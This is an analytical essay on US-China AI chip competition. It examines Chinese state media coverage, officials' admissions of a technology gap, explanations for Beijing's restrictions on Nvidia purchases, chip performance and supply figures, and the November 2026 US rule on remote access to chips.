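State media often argue that American restrictions speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), published on 23 November, makes this argument in detail. Nvidia had just stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Washington had also begun to require licences in some cases where Chinese companies rent computing power on chips in data centres abroad.

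Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese technology research institute, told the paper that the restrictions could hurt Nvidia in the long run. Chen said Chinese developers who can't count on Nvidia's chips will spend time and money adapting their software to Chinese ones. Once their models run reliably on those chips, CUDA will give them less reason to return to Nvidia.

This argument is reasonable for software but weaker for manufacturing. Export controls keep Chinese foundries from buying the best tools, and demand from developers alone will not produce an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

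The experts in the article also made fairly limited claims about Chinese chips. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Commerce Ministry research academy, said they could already replace "some of their foreign counterparts". Chen thought that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could handle many of the tasks in running a trained model, but that training the next generation of top models would be much harder. That training requires thousands or even tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for months, with fast links between them. He expected the H20s and H200s already in China to keep companies' current operations going for another six to 12 months.

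### Admissions that China is behind

Xi has acknowledged a gap. On 25 April 2025 he chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks, each on a single topic with a lecture from an outside expert. Trivium China (2025) noted that AI was the only science and technology topic to have had two sessions.

Xi told the Politburo that China must "face disparities head-on", according to a translation of the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The French news agency AFP used the word "gaps" instead in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Xi says China must ‘overcome’ AI chip challenges* (2025). Xi was speaking about AI as a whole and did not say how large the gaps were. But he called on China to master core technologies and gave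 high-end chips and basic software as his two examples. He also listed government procurement among the policies that should support AI. The newsletter Sinocism read the passage on chips as bad news for Nvidia's business in China.

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, said in an interview on the front page of People's Daily on 10 June 2025 that the US had exaggerated the company's achievements and that Huawei's individual chips were still one generation behind American ones. He also said that China would never catch up with the US without basic research. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025) is an annotated translation of the full interview.

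Later in the same interview, Ren said there was no need to worry about chips, because stacking and clustering them gave results that matched the state of the art. This is consistent with his earlier remark, which was about the performance of each chip. A whole system can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it then also needs more electricity. China has plenty of electricity, as Ren pointed out, but its foundries struggle to make enough advanced chips.

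China Daily put Ren's optimism in the headline of *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs* (Ma, 2025) and reported the one-generation gap further down.

Ren also had reasons to make Huawei look weak. In May, the US Commerce Department had warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate export controls, and American and Chinese trade negotiators were meeting in London on the day the interview appeared. Schneider argues that both Huawei and the Chinese government gain from understating what Huawei and SMIC can do, since Washington might then see less harm in relaxing its controls on chipmaking tools. The interview is therefore weak evidence for the exact size of the gap, but it does show that the Party's main newspaper was willing to print an admission that a gap existed.

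Study Times addressed the problem indirectly in March 2026, in an article on the "extraordinary measures" promised in the 15th Five-Year Plan. The phrase had appeared the previous October in the Party's recommendations for the plan, and IGCC, a University of California research institute, called it a "vague but important edict". Study Times did little to clarify it. In the passages Trivium China translated, the article defined extraordinary measures as innovation in ways of thinking, organisation and policy tools.

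As examples, the article cited the American and European chips acts, which it said used legislation, massive subsidies and "localization requirements", meaning rules that favour local production. By this account, China would only be doing what its rivals already do. Chinese regulators had already imposed such a rule, which required new data centres with state funding to use Chinese AI chips.

Commentators below this level can name specific weaknesses, provided that they also praise progress. In a March 2026 column for the Chinese-language edition of Global Times, Sun Yin celebrated China's 96 papers at a leading chip-design conference, compared with 50 from the US. The column also listed advanced manufacturing processes, advanced packaging, key equipment and core materials as chokepoints still under foreign control. Zhang's article on the V900 quotes an analyst, Ma Jihua, who named extreme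 ultraviolet lithography and chip-design software as key bottlenecks.

### How the tone changed

State media sounded more confident about Chinese chips in late 2026 than in mid-2025, and less hostile to Nvidia's. In August 2025, Yuyuan Tantian told readers that the H20 was unsafe. In November 2026, Global Times quoted an expert who expected H20s to keep Chinese companies running for up to a year, with no mention of backdoors. By then the paper was complaining that Washington kept changing the terms on which Nvidia could supply China. Coverage of Chinese chips had also moved from a chart on television to sales figures and customers.

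Some of this difference comes from comparing a combative Chinese social media account with an English-language newspaper written for foreigners. But the leadership's language changed in the same direction. In his New Year address for 2026, Xi said that China had made new breakthroughs in developing its own chips, a more cheerful message than his remarks to the Politburo eight months earlier. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that researchers also noticed more confidence in the March 2026 five-year plan, though they were comparing it with the mood five years earlier and discussing science policy in general.

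Admissions of shortcomings continued as the tone became more positive, and if anything they became more specific. By late 2026, Global Times was printing experts' views on which tasks Chinese chips could handle and which tools China still lacked.

### What state media leave out

The biggest omission is Beijing's part in keeping Nvidia out. The November 2026 Global Times article discusses at length how American policy disrupted Nvidia's sales to China, but does not mention that Chinese officials had repeatedly told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. Zhang's article cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about 50%. It presents these figures as part of the progress of Chinese chips, although a company can also gain market share when officials discourage customers from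 buying its main competitor's products.

Ministries also comment selectively. When Washington restricted remote access in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry objected that the measures undermined market rules and destabilised global chip supply chains. But the CAC and MIIT have not publicly explained their own instructions to buyers.

State media also say little about how Chinese chips are made. In the article on the V900, Zhang does not name the foundry that will make the chip, say how many Alibaba expects to produce, or compare it with any Nvidia chip.

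## What does this show about Beijing's own estimate of the gap?

Beijing has not published an estimate of how far Chinese AI chips trail American ones, so outsiders try to infer one from its restrictions on buying Nvidia chips. But those restrictions also depend on how much extra expense officials will accept to be independent of American suppliers. A government that expects Chinese chips to raise costs by half may still order companies to use them if it fears that Washington will cut off supplies.

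Analysts and news reports offer five main explanations. Chinese chips may already be good enough, or Chinese chipmakers may need guaranteed buyers. Officials may fear tracking and remote shutdown, or they may be bargaining for better chips. The fifth explanation is that ministries and companies may disagree. Several of these could be true at once, but they predict different things.

### Chinese chips are good enough

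The most direct evidence is a September 2025 Financial Times story about the RTX Pro 6000D. One unnamed person told the newspaper that regulators had summoned Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their chips compared with those Nvidia made for China. The regulators concluded that Chinese chips were "comparable to or exceeding" Nvidia's. Bishop (2025) quotes the passage in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China* and asks why Beijing would then want Chinese firms to give their money to an American company.

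The account comes from a single source, and the companies that regulators consulted were rating their own products. Even if the regulators' conclusion was right, it has little bearing on Nvidia's best chips, as the chipmakers' rated speeds show. The B300 is among the newest Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have rented abroad.

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
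|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,250 | 8.0 |

Computing speed matters most for training. A company that trains a model on 10,000 B300s would need about 152,000 Chinese chips that exactly matched the H20 to do the same work in the same time, even if the larger cluster lost no efficiency.

The gap is much smaller for running a model. The chip has to read the whole model from memory to write each word for a single user. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and a B300 about 114 times, so the B300 is only twice as fast.

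The 910C calculates more than five times as fast as the H20, but the B300 is nearly three times as fast as the 910C. A Chinese chip that only equalled the H20 would also have satisfied the regulators, so they could have reached the same finding whether they believed the gap was small or large.

The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. It estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. These ratios are higher than the table suggests, probably because Nvidia's newest chips gain the most from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers.

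Reuters found that month that Chinese firms still wanted Nvidia's chips, which suggests that quality wasn't the main reason for the bans. Firms considered the B30A, a stronger chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China, a good deal at about double the H20's price because it promised up to six times the power, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy*. Some companies were unimpressed by the RTX Pro 6000D, but they were holding out for the B30A, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

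Beijing should also have become stricter as Chinese chips improved, but it didn't. By October 2026 Chinese companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips to fill gaps in their computing power, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. China Money Network lists the RTX Pro 6000D among the models they bought, although the CAC had told companies to cancel orders for it a year earlier.

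### Chinese chipmakers need guaranteed buyers

Yang and Tong argue that the ban is "not about technical merit but about industrial policy and national power". On this view, Chinese chips would lose to foreign ones in an open market today, so Beijing restricts foreign chips while Chinese chipmakers grow. If that is right, we would expect Beijing to require Chinese chips wherever it controls the buyer, and to allow Nvidia's only where Chinese ones can't do the job.

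Beijing has done roughly that. In August 2025 the government told publicly owned data centres to get at least half their chips from Chinese producers, according to CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that under the 2026 national data-centre plan, domestic companies will supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. The July 2026 plan for the H200 also fits, because it let companies use the chip only for training.

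The chip shortage fits less well with the idea that Beijing restricts imports to give Chinese chipmakers captive buyers. Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026) describes a sellers' market in which a chipmaker that secures production capacity is almost sure of customers. Companies that can sell everything they make have little need for captive buyers. But the shortage could explain why Beijing relaxed its import restrictions in 2026, since imported Nvidia chips don't take sales from Huawei when Huawei has already sold out. If so, Beijing would probably tighten them again once Chinese output catches up with demand.

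### Officials fear tracking or remote shutdown

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said it summoned Nvidia over the H20 because of concerns about a possible backdoor. Those concerns could apply to a chip of any strength, so they are little evidence of how large Beijing thinks the gap is.

Security fears seem to affect where Nvidia's chips may be used more than whether China buys them. If these fears drove the policy, regulators would have treated the H200 at least as harshly as the H20. Instead, they approved it for ByteDance and Tencent, though they planned to keep it out of sensitive uses.

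Washington also doesn't need a hidden switch to hurt Chinese users, because it can stop the sale of new chips, however clean they are.

### Refusal is a bargaining move

Semafor's *China bans Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) suggested the September 2025 ban could be a way to push Washington into allowing exports of better chips. Bishop thought Beijing might want the B30A, Nvidia's best chips of the time, or looser controls on high-bandwidth memory. He said that if Trump approved the better chips and Beijing still didn't let companies buy them in bulk, that would show the Chinese market really was closed to Nvidia.

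Trump's approval of the H200 three months later came close to this test, because the H200 has roughly the same speed advantage over the H20 that the B30A was expected to have. Beijing told companies to buy it only when necessary, and about 20,000 had arrived by mid-August. Conflicting terms caused part of the delay. According to AI Central, Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told firms to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations.

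Still, if Beijing had been bargaining for better chips, it would probably have taken more of them. If it was holding out for even better ones, it miscalculated, because Washington tightened its rules in November 2026.

### Ministries and companies disagree

EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* summarises a commentary by Jeff Smith, director of the Heritage Foundation's Asian Studies Center. Smith says Huawei wants the government to block American chips so that Chinese software companies buy Chinese ones, but Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek urgently need Nvidia's. In December 2025, Alibaba and Tencent were already reported to be pressing the government for H200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

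Contradictory actions at the same time are better evidence that officials disagree than Beijing's reversals are, since a united government could also change its mind as a shortage got worse. In October 2025 customs officers were searching ports for smuggled Nvidia chips. Yet the Ministry of State Security had helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, according to a New York Times report cited by EconoTimes. A unit that reported directly to the minister led the effort.

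If both reports are right, one part of the state was searching for chips that another part was helping to bring in. Officials may therefore share a goal but disagree about how soon China can reach it, with no single official estimate of the gap.

### The gap in volume and manufacturing

According to China Money Network, Chinese companies will supply about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, around one million of them from factories overseas, while demand exceeds five million. These figures probably come from the same Financial Times report of October 2026, which also said that Chinese output had doubled. Shipment data support the rough scale. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor blog post citing Reuters and the research firm IDC, puts AI chip shipments in China at about two million in the first half of the year, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei.

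The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has come closest to giving an official estimate of the shortage. According to Caixin, the academy found that demand for AI computing power grew 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew 128%. If the two had been equal a year earlier, supply would now cover about 44% of demand. Between April and July, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all paused or limited new subscriptions for individual users because they lacked computing power.

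Chip counts understate the US lead because each Chinese chip is less powerful. The Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that the US will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's share below 1%, based on reported output of 750,000 of its newest chips. Smith cites an industry estimate that Nvidia alone will produce about 25 times as much capacity as Huawei, which would put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output. These estimates differ by a factor of four or more, but in all of them the gap is far bigger than the gap in performance per chip.

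Manufacturing is the main cause of the gap. AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and is running pilot production of a 5-nanometre process, but on older lithography machines. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made machine of this older type. Even the optimistic forecast in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) puts China's self-sufficiency in advanced chipmaking at only 66% by 2035.

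### The gap in software and training

Leaving CUDA is expensive, but not prohibitively so. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, cites one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation to Huawei's chips could add at least 50% to a project's time and cost. Moving a widely used open model may take a few developers only several extra weeks, while a difficult closed system could occupy about ten engineers for more than half a year.

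About five engineer-years is a trivial expense for Alibaba. The half-year delay matters more, because competitors release new models in the meantime. Just Security (2025) points out that Google moved beyond CUDA and now trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so Chinese companies can probably do the same. But Google could have its chips made in the world's best foundries, so it only had to solve the software problem.

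Chinese companies already use Chinese chips widely to run models, but less to train them, especially for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. As of June 2026, no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, according to Shen (2026), *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* counts 103 models that Chinese developers created in a single year, 100 of them trained on American hardware.

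The exceptions are getting more substantial. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had developed its very large LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

Beijing's conduct suggests that it sees training as the weak point of domestic chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. Tom's Hardware reported that China later had to withdraw demands that companies use domestic chips for training. The withdrawal is better evidence of what officials believe than the purchase bans are, because it meant giving up something they wanted.

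### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, effective three days later. The rule is a natural test because it removed Nvidia computing power without any decision by Beijing. If Chinese chips could easily take over the work, companies would have lost little.

According to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training schedules for the company's next models. In the same article, Alibaba said it was still assessing the consequences but that the rule could affect some of its plans to expand data centres around the world. Lau was talking to investors and had no obvious reason to alarm them, though a warning also gives a company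 an excuse for later delays.

The Institute for Progress estimates that American chips provide about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity available to China. Overseas rental accounts for 23% of the total, smuggled chips for 22% and legal purchases for 18%. Rental could have reached about a third by the end of 2027.

The rule pushed customers towards Chinese chipmakers, but shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads all fell, and the first three hit their lowest levels since listing, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The rule also tightened controls on foundries and packaging firms, which threatens the roughly one million chips that Chinese companies get from overseas factories. Investors apparently worried more about these companies getting chips made than about them finding buyers. Biren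 said it had already switched to domestic suppliers, and Iluvatar said its business was running normally.

The day after Washington announced the rule, Beijing condemned it as economic coercion and warned of countermeasures. This is weak evidence of how Beijing sees the gap, because governments protest against most sanctions. Beijing's long tolerance of overseas rental is stronger evidence. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-east Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tanna's *Top Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips*. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 processors in the region from the American company Oracle.

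Officials approved H200 imports one company at a time, so they almost certainly knew about contracts of that size. Renting chips sent money abroad and left Chinese companies exposed to the kind of cut-off that later came. Beijing probably accepted these drawbacks because it thought Chinese chips could not yet replace the rented ones, whether because of their quality, supply or software.

### "Not yet", or already confident?

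Smith concludes that China wants Nvidia out, but not yet. His commentary first ran in The National Interest in November 2026, and the Heritage Foundation published it on 3 December. He argues that Beijing reserves most of the home market and the running of models for Huawei, while keeping access to Nvidia's chips for training through limited imports, overseas rental and smuggling. Smith wants Washington to close all three routes, and his case for doing so is stronger if China depends on those chips. But his account explains both the bans and the exceptions, unlike most of the alternatives.

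The AI researcher Andrew Ng read the September 2025 ban as a sign of confidence. In *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, he wrote that China had progressed far enough in semiconductors to end its dependence on advanced American designs. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China didn't even want the H200.

There is a good case for this view. Beijing held back H200s when its companies were short of chips, which a government in a panic would not do. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system rivals comparable Nvidia systems, though it needs five times as many chips and much more energy. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had more than half of the home market by July 2026, although Nvidia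 still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

Most of this is evidence of confidence about where Chinese chips are heading, which Smith doesn't dispute. Holding back the H200 was also less bold than it looked, because Chinese companies could rent better Nvidia chips abroad at the time.
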